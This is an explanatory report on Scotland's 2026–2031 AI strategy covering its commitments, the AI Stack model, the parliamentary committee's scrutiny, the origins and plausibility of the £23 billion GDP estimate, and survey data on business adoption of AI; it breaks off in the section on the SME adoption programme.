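# Scotland's AI Strategy 2026–2031

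## What is Scotland's AI strategy, and what does it commit the government to?

The Scottish Government's *Scotland's Artificial Intelligence strategy 2026-2031* is a five-year plan to spread the use of artificial intelligence (AI) through Scottish businesses and public services, build up Scottish AI companies and attract data centres. Kate Forbes, then Deputy First Minister, and Richard Lochhead, then Minister for Business and Employment, signed the foreword and launched the strategy at the Edinburgh Futures Institute on 20 March 2026. The Data Lab, a University of Edinburgh innovation centre that helped to run the event, reported in *New AI Strategy launched at Edinburgh Futures Institute* (2026) that this was both ministers' final public appearance before they stood down at the coming election.

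The strategy's single stated purpose is to use AI to drive "responsible and inclusive growth across our economy" and to make "a positive difference at every level of society". The wording varies slightly between pages, and the action plan omits "inclusive", but growth always comes first. In support, the Scottish Government cites an estimate by the analysts GC Insight that AI could add more than £23 billion a year to Scotland's GDP by 2035.

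A strategy of this kind is a statement of policy with no legal force of its own, but members of the Scottish Parliament (MSPs) and the public can hold ministers to its promises. The ministers who made these promises left office within weeks of making them, following the Scottish election on 7 May 2026. The Scottish Government's *Alyn Smith joins Government* (2026) records that the First Minister has since named Alyn Smith as the new minister for innovation, technology and tertiary education. Smith is the second person to hold that post since the election.

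### Devolved and reserved powers

The Scottish Parliament and Government decide devolved matters in Scotland, and the UK Parliament and Government decide reserved ones. The Scotland Act 1998 lists the reserved matters, and everything else is devolved. *Devolved and Reserved Powers*, the Scottish Parliament's guide for the public, lists health and social services, education and training, planning and economic development as devolved.

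Several powers that an AI policy needs are reserved to the UK Parliament. *Devolved and reserved powers* (2026), a briefing for MSPs by the Scottish Parliament's researchers, lists electricity network regulation, employment law, corporation tax and most other major economic powers as reserved. Copyright is also reserved, which matters to musicians and writers whose work AI companies use.

Many projects depend on both devolved and reserved powers. A data centre near Glasgow, for example, needs planning permission, which is devolved, and a connection to the electricity grid, which is reserved. The Scottish Government can make planning permission easier to get, but it can only lobby for the grid connection. Its strongest tools for AI are advice and grants to businesses, running the health service, funding universities, and public purchasing, through which devolved bodies spent £17.5 billion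 on goods and services in 2023–24. The Scottish Government can therefore keep some of the strategy's promises alone, while others depend on decisions by the UK Government or companies.

### Where the strategy came from

The 2026–2031 strategy is Scotland's second AI strategy. The first, the Scottish Government's *Artificial intelligence strategy*, came out in March 2021 and was also meant to run for five years. Its vision was for Scotland to become a leader in "trustworthy, ethical and inclusive AI". Davidson (2021) highlighted that emphasis in *Trust and ethics placed at heart of Scotland's artificial intelligence strategy*, an article in the political magazine Holyrood.

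The government adopted five ethical principles for AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an international body of mostly rich countries. Under these principles, AI should benefit people and the planet; respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values; be open enough for people to understand and challenge its results; work robustly and safely throughout its life; and have identifiable people or organisations accountable for it. The principles are not legally binding. The government also adopted guidance on AI and children from UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency.

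The 2021 strategy covered economic growth as well as ethics. One of its three tracks of action, set out in the Scottish Government's *The Actions We Will Take*, was called "Build an AI Powerhouse" and included healthcare AI and green data centres as sources of growth. But its goal was trustworthy AI, with prosperity expected to be one of the benefits, whereas the goal of the 2026 strategy is "responsible" growth. The new strategy keeps the OECD principles unchanged.

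The second strategy grew out of the Programme for Government 2025–26, Scottish ministers' annual statement of their plans. In a letter to the Scottish Parliament's Economy and Fair Work Committee, Lochhead (2025) quoted its central aim, that Scotland should be a "supplier/creator of AI, and not just a consumer". To achieve this, he listed a national programme called AI Scotland and an AI adoption programme for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs, firms with fewer than 250 employees). He also promised an AI Action Plan before the end of 2025. The adoption programme began in September 2025 with £1 million. The action plan was published in March 2026, nearly three months late, as the largest part of the new strategy.

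To prepare the strategy, the Scottish Government held workshops with more than 100 experts, business leaders, academics and people from charities and other voluntary bodies. A six-member group drawn from the Scottish Technology Council guided the work; two members were university professors and the others came from technology companies and business support. In 2021, the government said it had consulted the public extensively, whereas its account of the 2026 consultation names industry groups, universities, agencies and voluntary organisations. The strategy promises an engagement programme for the wider public in its first year.

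Meanwhile, the Economy and Fair Work Committee ran a short inquiry, taking evidence on 5, 12 and 19 November 2025. According to the Scottish Parliament's *The economic potential of Artificial Intelligence*, its remit covered economic value, infrastructure, public-sector productivity, the workforce and the governance of AI systems. The committee's convener set out the findings in a letter to the minister on 6 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Scottish economy*. Johnson (2026) agreed with witnesses that the biggest risk was to do nothing, and pressed the government to make choices.

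Steven Grier, an industry adviser, asked whether Scotland wanted to be an "adapter", which helps its businesses use AI well enough to stay competitive, or to be bolder and try to become a global AI centre. Grier thought the answer should decide where money, training and infrastructure went. The committee called this "a key decision" for the strategy. It also asked the government to say which areas it was putting first, where its limited resources would go, and why. Other witnesses had suggested areas to prioritise. Seth Finegan of the technology firm Informed Solutions named life sciences, healthcare and clean energy, and Heather Thomson of The Data Lab thought Scotland could lead in responsible AI.

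### The AI Stack

Ministers organised the strategy around a model that they call the AI Stack. In software a stack is a set of technologies that build on one another. The Scottish Government stretches the word to cover everything in a country that bears on AI, and divides it into eight layers:

- Users are the people who meet AI in public services and elsewhere, and who should be able to tell when it is in use and what it can and cannot do.
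- Adoption and skills covers the use of AI by organisations of all kinds, which the government counts as successful when leaders have thought through what AI means for them and their staff, even if they decide against using it everywhere.
- Companies and products means the Scottish firms that make AI, which ministers want to see grow and sell abroad without leaving Scotland.
- Innovation, research and development is mainly the work of universities and colleges, whose research the government rates highly and whose record of turning research into businesses it does not.
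- Data centres and infrastructure takes in the buildings that house the computers on which AI runs, together with their electricity, water and fibre connections.
- Semiconductors are the chips and related hardware, a field in which Scotland has more than 50 companies with a combined turnover above £1.2 billion a year.
- Data refers chiefly to the records of public bodies, which in the government's own judgement are scattered and often slow to obtain.
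- Regulation is the set of rules that protect people's privacy, property and well-being and tell businesses what they may do.

The government's diagram groups the first six layers together and puts the last two, data and rules, in a ring around them because they affect all the others. For example, a hospital that wants software to read scans needs images to test it on and must protect the patients they come from. A start-up needs data to build a product and must know which laws the product has to meet. The other layers also affect data and rules in turn. The government gives the example of research, which depends on data and also produces better ways of processing it at the scale AI requires.

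The Stack is useful as a checklist. It makes it hard to announce a data centre and forget about skills, or to fund start-ups that cannot get any data. It is much less useful for deciding between the layers, and the government does not offer it for that purpose. The layers are "non-hierarchical", and a layer's position does not indicate its importance. Ministers reason that if outputs and activity rise in every layer, the strategy will achieve its purpose. That assumes a lot, because activity can rise without anyone being better off, and the layers can compete with one another. The government admits elsewhere in the strategy that AI uses a great deal of energy and that someone will have to choose how to allocate power.

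### Outcomes and the ten key actions

The strategy sets two broad outcomes for 2031 under each of four headings. The People and Skills outcomes are widespread AI literacy and trust, and an adaptable workforce. The Companies and Innovation outcomes are research leadership across sectors, and strong technology clusters with a steady supply of growing firms. The Infrastructure outcomes are investment in data centres, energy and water that serves the wider good, and AI becoming part of the country's critical infrastructure in support of public services. The Data and Regulation outcomes are safe data sharing, and good governance in line with the OECD principles.

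The action plan then breaks these down into four detailed outcomes for each layer of the Stack, 32 in all. They describe desirable results in general terms, without numerical targets. About the closest to a number is the outcome that by 2031 Scotland will be "a credible player in global AI markets", with companies capable of "unicorn-scale valuations" (a unicorn is a private company worth at least a billion dollars).

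The firmer promises are the ten key actions, which the Scottish Government says it will complete before the end of March 2027. In shortened form they are:

1. Make AI Scotland the flagship programme for delivering the strategy and for showing Scotland's AI strengths abroad.
2. Appoint AI Industry Champions for priority sectors and regions, who will report to an independent Expert Advisory Board.
3. Start a nationwide engagement programme to hear people's concerns and build trust.
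4. Put into effect a framework for safe, ethical and efficient AI in health and social care.
5. Roll out a renewed AI adoption programme for SMEs, with a new AI Leadership Academy.
6. Set up a Future Jobs Panel to assess AI's effects on work and guide skills planning.
7. Pilot an accelerator that puts fast-growing AI companies in touch with experienced entrepreneurs and investors.
8. Launch a programme that brings AI expertise from companies and universities into public services.
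9. Promote Scotland, with partners, as a centre for green data centres, and get the most from the Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone, an area that the UK Government has designated for faster development of AI data centres.
10. Pilot a "data matchmaking" service that gives organisations access to trusted public-sector datasets.

An outsider could check eight of these in April 2027, including whether the government has appointed champions and set up a jobs panel. Numbers 1 and 9 are harder to check because promoting Scotland and maximising the economic potential of a growth zone have no clear end point.

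Even the checkable commitments promise actions rather than results, and none sets a quantity. An accelerator pilot would fulfil number 7 whether it had three companies or three hundred, and launching the engagement programme would fulfil number 3 even if the government learned from it that people distrust AI. This is defensible for a first year, because new programmes need to exist before anyone can measure them. But if the government completed all ten commitments, MSPs would know that the programmes were in place and very little about whether they worked.

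The action plan's eight layers contain about three dozen actions that the Scottish Government sets out to take "by 2027", including most of the ten key actions, one of which appears twice. Many of the others are softer commitments. Ten of the three dozen begin with the words "Work with", including four of the five in the data centre layer. This reflects the division of powers. Private investors decide whether to build data centres, local councils decide on sites, and UK authorities set the terms of access to the grid, which leaves the Scottish Government to coordinate and persuade. Its role in regulation is similar, and the first action there is to advocate a UK approach that would put the OECD principles into law.

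### Three phases, and actions for one

The strategy has three phases, covering 2026–27, 2027–29 and 2029–31. Every action in the plan belongs to the first phase. For the remaining four years the plan sets only outcomes, and ministers are to add actions in updates in 2027 and 2029. In his reply to the committee, Lochhead (2026) added that each phase would end with an evaluation of delivery and progress.

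Working in phases makes sense because AI changes quickly, and a detailed programme for 2030 written in early 2026 would be guesswork. Professor Mark Schaffer of Heriot-Watt University had told the committee that the strategy could not be static, and suggested a review every year. The first update comes after a year, but the later gaps are two years long. The government also promises "regular reports on progress" but doesn't say how often they will appear.

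Scotland's AI Strategy 2026–2031 commits the government to much less than its title suggests. Ministers have made detailed promises for only one year. Their aims for the full five years are hopes, and their successors will have to supply the rest of the plan.

The data matchmaking pilot shows how the strategy's actions are supposed to lead to its outcomes. According to the government, public bodies hold valuable data in separate systems, and researchers or companies face a slow and complicated process to use it. By March 2027, a pilot is to connect some of these organisations with datasets they can trust. In the same period, officials are to find out what blocks access, and a joint leadership group with local councils is to coordinate how public bodies handle data. The intended outcome is that by 2031, secure and anonymised datasets will be easy to obtain across organisational boundaries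 and will support high-quality research and innovation.

The government does not spell out the steps in between. Presumably, the pilot would show which requests public bodies can meet safely and where the others get stuck, and officials would change the rules, contracts or computer systems responsible. The 2027 update would then open the service to more users and datasets, and by 2029 it would be routine.

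Any of those steps could fail, most likely the move from pilot to ordinary service. Grier told the committee that pilots in the Scottish public sector generally fail because organisations are "not bold enough to roll them out", and other witnesses blamed fragmentation and fear of scrutiny. The strategy sets no test that the pilot must pass before it expands, and no budget for the expansion. The timing of the supporting work is also uncertain. The action plan promises the coordinated approach with local government by 2027, but Lochhead's reply gives 2028, the date in an earlier plan for digital public services.

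### Did the government answer the committee?

Lochhead sent the strategy to the committee on 23 March 2026, three days after its launch, with a point-by-point response to 17 of the committee's findings. The strategy often includes the particular measures MSPs asked for, or something close to them. They wanted a review cycle, and the strategy is divided into phases. They also passed on witnesses' calls for leadership training, campaigns on the benefits of AI and better planning for jobs at risk, which the strategy addresses with the Leadership Academy, the engagement programme and the Future Jobs Panel.

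Other replies were less substantive. The committee wanted successful AI pilots spread across the public sector, especially in the National Health Service (NHS). Lochhead answered that the strategy could not practically cover all the government's work on AI, and referred MSPs to two existing plans for public services. When asked for sustained, multi-year funding, he said a business case for AI Scotland, due by March 2027, would probably consider it. On the creative industries, he noted that copyright is reserved to the UK Parliament and committed to working with the UK Government. The numbered responses omit the committee's call to benchmark the strategy against international best practice.

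The committee thought that stakeholders should be *required* to show how they had put a responsible AI framework into practice. Lochhead said that a framework for public bodies was still in development, and that those bodies must use the Scottish AI Register, a public list of the AI systems they use. Everyone else, including private companies, will be "encouraged" to draw on the framework and the register, but not required to.

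When Grier posed a choice between adapting and leading, Lochhead replied by quoting the strategy's purpose and pointing to its outcomes. This does not answer the question, since a country could pursue responsible and inclusive growth either by adapting or by becoming a global AI centre. The strategy contains support for both readings. In the foreword, Forbes and Lochhead write of a chance "to lead instead of follow", and in the introduction the Scottish Government says it wants a place among the nations "seeking to lead in the world of AI". The first-year actions are mostly more modest, such as help for small firms, a jobs panel and a few pilots. Someone who read only the actions would conclude that Scotland had chosen to adapt, with some support for its own AI companies.

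The strategy argues in passing that adoption feeds leadership: when public services buy AI they enlarge the market for Scottish start-ups, and when they use it responsibly they build the trust that further adoption needs. Ministers could fairly say, on this basis, that the choice between the two is a false one, and a country of Scotland's size probably cannot produce AI companies without customers at home to try things out on. Even so, the two aims can compete for scarce money, which is what the committee was asking about, and the strategy does not say which would take priority.

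The request for priorities got a slightly better response. Lochhead gave two answers, one of which was that future work would focus on the strategy's list of six sectoral strengths: healthcare and life sciences, advanced manufacturing and robotics, financial services, renewable energy and climate science, space, and the creative industries. These are real strengths, and the strategy gives evidence for several of them, but six is a lot given that the committee had warned against "trying to compete on every front". Only one of the ten key actions, the health and social care framework, is aimed at a specific sector on the list.

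His other answer was the AI Stack. He wrote that the "case for change" for each layer provides a basis for deciding which actions and resources come first. These cases give reasons for the government to act in each layer, but not for it to do more in one than in another, because the Stack does not rank the layers and the action plan gives no funding figure for any of its actions.

The ten key actions still imply a rough ranking. Adoption, skills and public trust are well represented, while semiconductors and regulation have no key action. That order may be sensible, since regulation is largely for the UK government to decide and chip-making is expensive, but the committee had asked for the reasons and the Scottish Government has not given them. The plan's clearest choice is about semiconductors, even though they have no key action. The Scottish Government says that Scotland should compete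 on focused innovation for selected applications, and it names four niches: photonics (the use of light to carry and process information), chip design, power electronics and advanced packaging.

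## Where does the £23 billion figure come from?

The £23 billion figure comes from *Quantifying the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Scottish Economy*, a 2025 report by the consultancy GC Insight. Scottish Enterprise, Scotland's largest public agency for business growth, commissioned it. The Scottish Government gives these details in a footnote to the strategy and says it used the report "with permission". In the main text, it also quotes the report's figure of £140.75 billion for total additional GDP from 2025 to 2035. Both figures depend on "the right investment and leadership across our economy".

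The note about permission suggests that the report was not public when the strategy came out in March 2026. It is now a free download in Scottish Enterprise's online library, *Research, evaluation and insight*. It is listed between the economic commentaries for August and October 2026, so the agency probably added it around then. If so, MSPs and journalists had the £23 billion figure for about six months before they could see how it was calculated.

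The Scottish Government's launch press release, *Harnessing the benefits of AI*, describes the estimate as "independent analysis". It is independent in the sense that the analysts at GC Insight don't work for ministers. GC Insight describes itself as a "profit for purpose" social enterprise, formed from The Growth Company, ekosgen and Winning Moves, with public, private and charitable clients. Its job advert, *Senior Consultant*, lists about 50 staff across four offices, including one in Glasgow.

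But Scottish Enterprise, which paid for the work, has an interest in the result. Its job is to promote growth, and the government counts the enterprise agencies among its partners in AI Scotland, the programme that the estimate helps to justify. This doesn't show that GC Insight distorted its estimate, but "independent" is a weaker guarantee here than it would be for the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's official forecaster, which reports to the UK Parliament by law and has no AI programme to promote.

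The UK Government has already had to revisit a similar figure. Its AI Opportunities Action Plan included a claim that AI could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030, and in October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked for the evidence. The minister Kanishka Narayan replied, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the figure came from a 2023 report by the consultancy Public First, which Google had commissioned. Narayan then gave the government's own newer estimate of £55 billion to £140 billion in 2030, and called it "hugely uncertain". The top of that range is about a third of the original figure.

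### What the headline leaves out

The Scottish Government quotes GC Insight's results without giving the method, the range of outcomes or the baseline forecast used to calculate "additional" GDP. These details matter because estimates of this kind depend heavily on a few assumptions.

One common approach starts from jobs. For its own UK estimate, the consultancy BCG scores each occupation by how much of its work AI could affect, assumes a productivity gain for that work, adds up the gains across the economy and converts the total into GDP. The result depends on the assumed gain, so BCG runs several scenarios with different values.

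Another approach starts from companies. For the UK Government's *The wider economic impacts of emerging technologies in the UK*, researchers interviewed 504 businesses about their investment in new technology and built baseline, optimistic and pessimistic scenarios for adoption. They then ran the scenarios through a computable general equilibrium model, which simulates how prices, wages and demand across all industries adjust to one another. This kind of model can capture side effects that simple addition misses, such as one growing industry drawing workers away from another.

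A reader checking the £23 billion against the full report would want to find the growth forecast without AI, the share of work or firms that AI affects, the gain assumed for each, and whether the total is in today's prices or 2035 prices. It would also help to know how much the total changes under different assumptions. Stating a ten-year total to the nearest £10 million implies far more precision than any forecast of AI's effects can have.

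### The AI sector and the whole economy

Ministers have used the £23 billion figure to make two different claims. Scotland's AI Strategy 2026–2031 says that AI could generate an additional £23 billion in annual GDP, while the press release says that "the AI sector could be worth £23 billion to the Scottish economy".

The additional GDP covers the whole economy. If an engineering firm in Aberdeen wins more contracts by using American software to plan its maintenance work, Scottish GDP rises, but Scotland's AI sector does not grow. The size of the sector is the output of the companies that make AI, and not all of that output is additional. A Scottish AI company might employ programmers who would otherwise have written other software. The sector would then grow by the company's full output, but GDP would grow by much less.

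The sector claim is also hard to believe. The Scottish Government's web page *Artificial intelligence (AI)* values the country's entire digital technology sector at £6.87 billion. The AI sector alone would have to grow to more than three times that size.

Press coverage has used both versions. Eunson (2026), in *Scotland a “serious global player” in capitalising on AI economy*, reported for a local news site that AI could contribute £23 billion a year, which is close to the strategy's wording. *Scottish government sets out AI plans for the next five years*, on the technology site ITPro, combined the two, describing an AI sector worth an extra £23 billion and then giving the cumulative figure for additional GDP.

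The difference matters for policy because building a £23 billion AI industry would mean putting money into start-ups and data centres, whereas adding £23 billion of output would mostly mean helping ordinary businesses to use AI well. Neither version is an estimate of what the strategy will add, since Scottish firms would buy AI even if the Scottish Government had no AI policy, and much of any gain would happen anyway. The condition about investment and leadership implies that some of the £23 billion depends on good decisions, but ministers have not said how much, or whose decisions they mean.

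### When the gains would have to arrive

The two results together allow a rough check on timing. Suppose AI added nothing to Scottish GDP in 2025, and its contribution then rose by £2.3 billion every year until it reached £23 billion in 2035. The eleven years would sum to:

23 × (0 + 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 1.0) = 23 × 5.5 = £126.5 billion

GC Insight's total is £140.75 billion, which is £14.25 billion (11%) more than a straight line from zero to £23 billion would give. The wording "more than £23 billion" doesn't explain the gap, because a straight line from zero would have to reach £25.6 billion to give that total. Either AI was already adding something in 2025, or the gains come faster in the early years than in the later ones. If growth followed a straight line, AI would have to have added about £2.6 billion in 2025, more than 1% of GDP. If GC Insight discounted later years, as economists often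 do when adding up future benefits, the early gains would have to be larger still.

There is little sign of an early gain. The Scottish Government's *Scottish economic insights* (2026), published in the same month as the strategy, says that gains from AI "are yet to be realised in productivity statistics". Andrew Robertson, who leads the research team at Glasgow City Region, made the same point about local data in Glasgow Chamber of Commerce's *Glasgow City Region analysis on the impact of AI*. This is weak evidence that there has been no gain, because the statistics are noisy and a gain of 1% could go undetected.

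The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) expects nearly the opposite path. The Scottish Government cites the OBR's briefing paper, *Forecasting productivity* (2025), in the sentence after the £140.75 billion figure. According to the Scottish Government's economists, the OBR thinks the gains could follow a J-curve, in which businesses spend years paying for new systems, training and reorganisation before they see much return. AI's boost to annual productivity growth would reach only 0.1 percentage points by the fifth year and accelerate after that. The OBR also models an S-curve, in which gains come sooner and later level off, but considers it less likely.

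A J-curve would make the total much smaller. For example, if AI's contribution grew with the square of the years elapsed and still reached £23 billion in 2035, the total would be about £89 billion, some £52 billion below GC Insight's. The Scottish Government cites two pieces of work in support of the same argument, but they seem to disagree about when the benefits will come.

### How large is £23 billion?

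Researchers at the Scottish Parliament put Scotland's onshore GDP at £219 billion in 2025, or £231 billion with offshore oil and gas. £23 billion is 10.5% of the onshore economy and 10% of the larger total. AI would have to add about 1 percentage point to growth every year for the onshore economy to be 10.5% bigger after ten years than it would otherwise be.

That slightly overstates what AI would need to add, because the economy should grow by 2035 even without it. If the economy grew by 1.1% a year without AI, £23 billion would be 9.4% of GDP in 2035, and AI would need to add about 0.9 percentage points to annual growth. If GC Insight's figure is in 2035 prices, after a decade of 2% inflation, AI would need to add about three-quarters of a point.

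Any of these would greatly improve Scotland's prospects. The Fraser of Allander Institute's *Economic Commentary* (2026), from the University of Strathclyde, forecasts growth of 0.9% in 2026, 1.0% in 2027 and 1.1% in 2028. In January, the Scottish Fiscal Commission, Scotland's official forecaster, predicted 1.3% in both 2026 and 2027. To deliver £23 billion, AI would have to nearly double the growth rate and keep it at that level for a decade.

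### What other economists expect

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ by more than a factor of ten. The best-known low estimate is from Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel prize-winning economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who published *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* in 2024. Acemoglu multiplies the share of work that AI will affect by the average saving on that work. He takes about 20% of tasks in the American economy as exposed to AI, assumes that firms can profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, and puts the average cost saving at 14.4%:

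0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

This is a productivity rise of about 0.66% over the whole decade. Allowing for the investment that comes with it, he expects GDP to be about 1% to 1.6% higher.

Critics mostly accept the formula but dispute the numbers Acemoglu puts into it. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, which often needs cameras and custom systems and so costs more to install than a chatbot. The savings estimates come from experiments with early language models. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, in *AI and Growth* (2024), ran the same calculation with other readings of the evidence and got between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points of extra productivity growth *a year*, with a median of 0.68. Another objection is that the formula covers only cheaper ways of doing existing work, and leaves out new products and the possibility that AI speeds up research. Acemoglu thinks these will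 matter little within ten years, but that judgement looks less safe now than it did in 2024.

The official UK estimates fall between these extremes. According to the Scottish Government's economists, the OBR's central view is that AI will add about 0.2 points to annual productivity growth within its forecast period. Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025) reported that the OBR thought the boost could reach 0.8 points within ten years, mostly in the second half of the decade. According to Narayan's answer, the UK Government's newer assessment is that AI adoption and data investment could add 0.4 to 1.3 points.

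The Learning and Work Institute, a research charity, worked with the Rigby Foundation to model gains by 2035, the same end year GC Insight used. It found that training the whole workforce in AI could raise UK productivity by about 2.3% by then, worth up to £80 billion, according to Business Quarter's *AI skills gap threatens £80bn productivity prize* (2026). The estimate covers skills and wider adoption, which is somewhat narrower than everything AI might do.

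The table below applies these estimates to Scotland's onshore GDP in 2025. It assumes that Scotland gains in proportion to the larger economy, that people work the same hours, and that each annual boost lasts ten years, which not all the forecasters claim.

| Forecaster | Estimate | Equivalent annual gain for Scotland after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | GDP 1% to 1.6% higher | £2 billion to £3.5 billion |
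| OBR, central view | 0.2 points a year | £4 billion |
| Learning and Work Institute | Productivity 2.3% higher | £5 billion |
| Aghion and Bunel, median | 0.68 points a year | £15 billion |
| OBR, highest boost in every year | 0.8 points a year | £18 billion |
| UK Government | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year | £9 billion to £30 billion |
| GC Insight | More than £23 billion a year by 2035 | £23 billion |

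The £23 billion is within the range of serious estimates, but towards the top. The row for the OBR's highest boost is very generous because it applies the full boost from the first year, while the OBR expects growth to build up to that level over years. If the boost rose evenly to 0.1 percentage points in year five, then by a constant proportion each year to 0.8 points in year ten, Scotland would gain about £5 billion. The table also leaves out inflation and ordinary growth. With 2% inflation and 1.1% growth a year, the other forecasters' equivalents would be about 36% higher in 2035, and the OBR's highest boost, applied from the first year, would be worth nearly £25 billion.

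The UK Government's figures for 2030 allow a check at an earlier date. Its central estimate is £120 billion of gross value added, a measure close to GDP. Scotland's onshore economy is about 7.2% of the UK's, so its proportional share would be £8.6 billion, or £10.1 billion at the top of the UK Government's range. If GC Insight's £23 billion built up from zero in equal yearly steps, it would reach £11.5 billion in 2030.

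Even a proportional share may overstate Scotland's gain. Scottish Financial News' *£16.7bn Artificial Intelligence boost for Scottish GDP by 2030* reported an older estimate by the accountancy firm PwC that AI would raise GDP by up to 10.3% in the UK but only about 8.4% in Scotland. However, PwC expected most of a comparable gain five years sooner than GC Insight did.

A smaller figure of £13 billion, about 6% of Scotland's onshore GDP in 2025, circulated around the time of the 2021 strategy. A different target year, price level or starting forecast could account for much of the £10 billion difference, so it does not mean that AI's prospects improved by that much in five years. The government does not mention the earlier figure in its case for the new strategy.

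The government's own economists don't seem to rely on the £23 billion figure either. Their March 2026 discussion of AI and the economic outlook draws on the OBR and the Bank of England and doesn't use GC Insight's estimate. That is reasonable for a short-term outlook, but it also shows that the government treats AI very differently when forecasting the economy than when promoting a strategy.

### What would make the figure too high or too low?

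If the £23 billion figure proves too high, the most likely reason is that businesses use AI without changing much about how they work. Prosper's *Milestone reached as AI use spreads across the Scottish economy* (2026) reports that, in a June 2026 survey of more than 300 Scottish firms, 64% said they had used AI within the past three months, compared with about 50% in the survey one quarter earlier. But that percentage counts a firm that uses a chatbot to draft emails the same as one that has rebuilt its production line. The Learning and Work Institute warns that shallow adoption is already limiting the gains across the UK.

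European data give some support for optimism about firms that go further. Colajanni (2026), in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, a paper for the business association Eurochambres, found that labour productivity tends to be higher where more firms use AI, especially for image recognition and for automating processes. The paper's fixed-effects regression removes lasting differences between the groups compared, but it can't fully rule out that businesses adopt AI because they are already becoming more productive. In every country studied, small and medium-sized firms lagged behind large ones, which would hold back the gains in Scotland too.

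Some of the benefit would also leave the country. When a Scottish company pays an American one for AI, the payment is an import, and only the value that the Scottish company creates beyond it adds to Scottish GDP. The total would shrink further if people who lost work to AI took a long time to find other jobs. The Scottish Government's economists also warn that disappointing returns on AI investment could make markets fall sharply and harm the wider economy.

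The strongest recent evidence on the other side is that UK growth has picked up. In December 2026, the accountancy firm EY (2026) raised its forecast for UK growth that year from 0.9% to 1.6%, and attributed 53% of the growth to sectors that are adopting AI rapidly. *EY lifts UK growth forecast to 1.6 per cent on AI investment* (Ingham, 2026) reported that EY expects AI to add £50 billion by 2030. Those sectors would have grown somewhat without AI, so the 53% is not all due to AI. Investment also counts towards GDP in the year companies spend the money, whether or not the equipment later makes anyone more productive. Building data centres could temporarily lift Scotland's GDP in the same way.

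AI has improved a great deal since GC Insight did its work in 2025, especially at carrying out long tasks with little supervision. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* describes futures in which progress slows, continues or takes off. In its "Slow Burn" scenario, slower progress and limited adoption leave the economy little better off, but so far progress has not slowed. An estimate based on what AI could do in 2023 or 2024 would now understate the share of work AI can do, and perhaps the savings too.

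Even with better AI, training staff, reorganising firms and opening up data take time, so the benefits could still come late. Scotland might then reach £23 billion a year by 2035 but fall tens of billions short of the £140.75 billion total.

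## How does the strategy help businesses adopt AI, and what does it offer workers?

Most of the growth ministers hope to get from AI depends on ordinary firms, such as hotels, builders and engineering workshops, finding good uses for it. The Scottish Government funds a programme of free advice, training and small grants for SMEs, which cost about £1 million in 2025–26 and has £1.8 million for its second year. The strategy offers workers much less: a commitment to the government's Fair Work policy, some short courses and a panel to study how AI affects jobs.

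### How many Scottish businesses use AI?

In the strategy, the Scottish Government says that 30.7% of businesses use AI, and that 61.9% of the SMEs that responded to a survey in March 2025 did not. Both figures come from the Business Insights and Conditions Survey (BICS), a voluntary survey that the Office for National Statistics runs every fortnight across the UK. They describe different firms at different times, so they need not add up to 100%.

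The 30.7% figure is for December 2025 and covers businesses with ten or more employees, according to the Scottish Government's *Business Insights and Conditions in Scotland (wave 147)* (2026). The 61.9% figure is nine months older and excludes large firms, which use AI more. Firms can also answer that they are not sure. The Scottish Government's *BICS weighted Scotland estimates* for March 2025 put the share of SMEs using AI at 19.5%, so if 61.9% were not using it, about 18.6% presumably didn't know, almost as many as said yes. An owner may not know whether the firm's accounting software contains AI or whether staff use chatbots. The 18.6% estimate is valid only if the government weighted both percentages in the same way, and its phrase "that responded" leaves some doubt about that.

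The government used the 61.9% figure to argue for a renewed adoption programme. It called the March 2025 survey the "latest", although it had published the December results two months before the strategy came out. By December, the share of SMEs using AI had risen from 19.5% to 28.9%. The newer results would have made the problem look less severe, but they also support the government's argument, because most SMEs still weren't using AI as far as they knew.

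The Scottish results are based on responses from about a thousand firms. The Scottish Government's *Business Insights and Conditions in Scotland (wave 162)* (2026), for example, reports that 1,077 businesses with at least ten employees and a site in Scotland replied in August 2026. Large firms are overrepresented in the raw responses, so statisticians weight the answers to match the actual mix of industries and business sizes.

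The survey has some gaps that make it less useful for judging an AI policy. The Scottish estimates exclude firms with fewer than ten employees because too few of them reply, yet these firms make up the great majority of Scottish businesses. The estimates also exclude farming, finance and electricity supply, although the government lists financial services and renewable energy among Scotland's strengths. And they don't account for differences between a company's sites, so a retailer that uses AI only at its English head office could count as a Scottish user.

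SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI* reports that 21% of the 1,320 UK micro and small businesses surveyed used AI regularly in 2026, and only 6% had built it into daily work across the business.

Among the larger firms that the Scottish estimates cover, use of AI has grown quickly but unevenly. The share using AI rose from 20.5% in March 2025 to 26.7% in September, according to the Scottish Government's *BICS weighted Scotland estimates* (2025), and then to 30.7% in December. It was flat over the winter, at 30.2% in March 2026, according to the Scottish Government's *Business Insights and Conditions in Scotland (wave 153)* (2026). By June 2026 it had reached 34.8% overall and 80.5% among information and communication firms, according to *Business Insights and Conditions in Scotland (wave 159)* (2026).

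The Fraser of Allander Institute's Scottish Business Monitor put the figure at 64% in the same month, but it counts any use in the previous three months. BICS gives firms a list of technologies and counts the firms currently using at least one. A firm that only occasionally uses a chatbot might therefore count as a user in the Monitor but not in BICS.

BICS is the better guide to the trend because its method is public and its sample is larger. The Monitor is probably more accurate on casual use. Holyrood's *Almost two-thirds of Scottish businesses adopt AI* reports that a majority of firms in every major sector now use AI, including nearly three-quarters in services, but that most describe their use as low to moderate. Neither survey's headline figure shows how deeply firms can build AI into their work, which Mairi Spowage, director of the Fraser of Allander Institute, said is now the key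 question in the institute's *Almost two thirds of Scottish businesses now using AI*.

### The first adoption programme

The SME AI Adoption Programme ran from September 2025 to 31 March 2026. The three enterprise agencies and The Data Lab provided most of it, and the Scottish Government's *Embracing the economic potential of AI* also names the Scottish AI Alliance as a partner. Firms could take courses, apply for grants, or get specialist advice without hiring anyone. South of Scotland Enterprise's *AI Scotland* also mentions roadshows for rural businesses.

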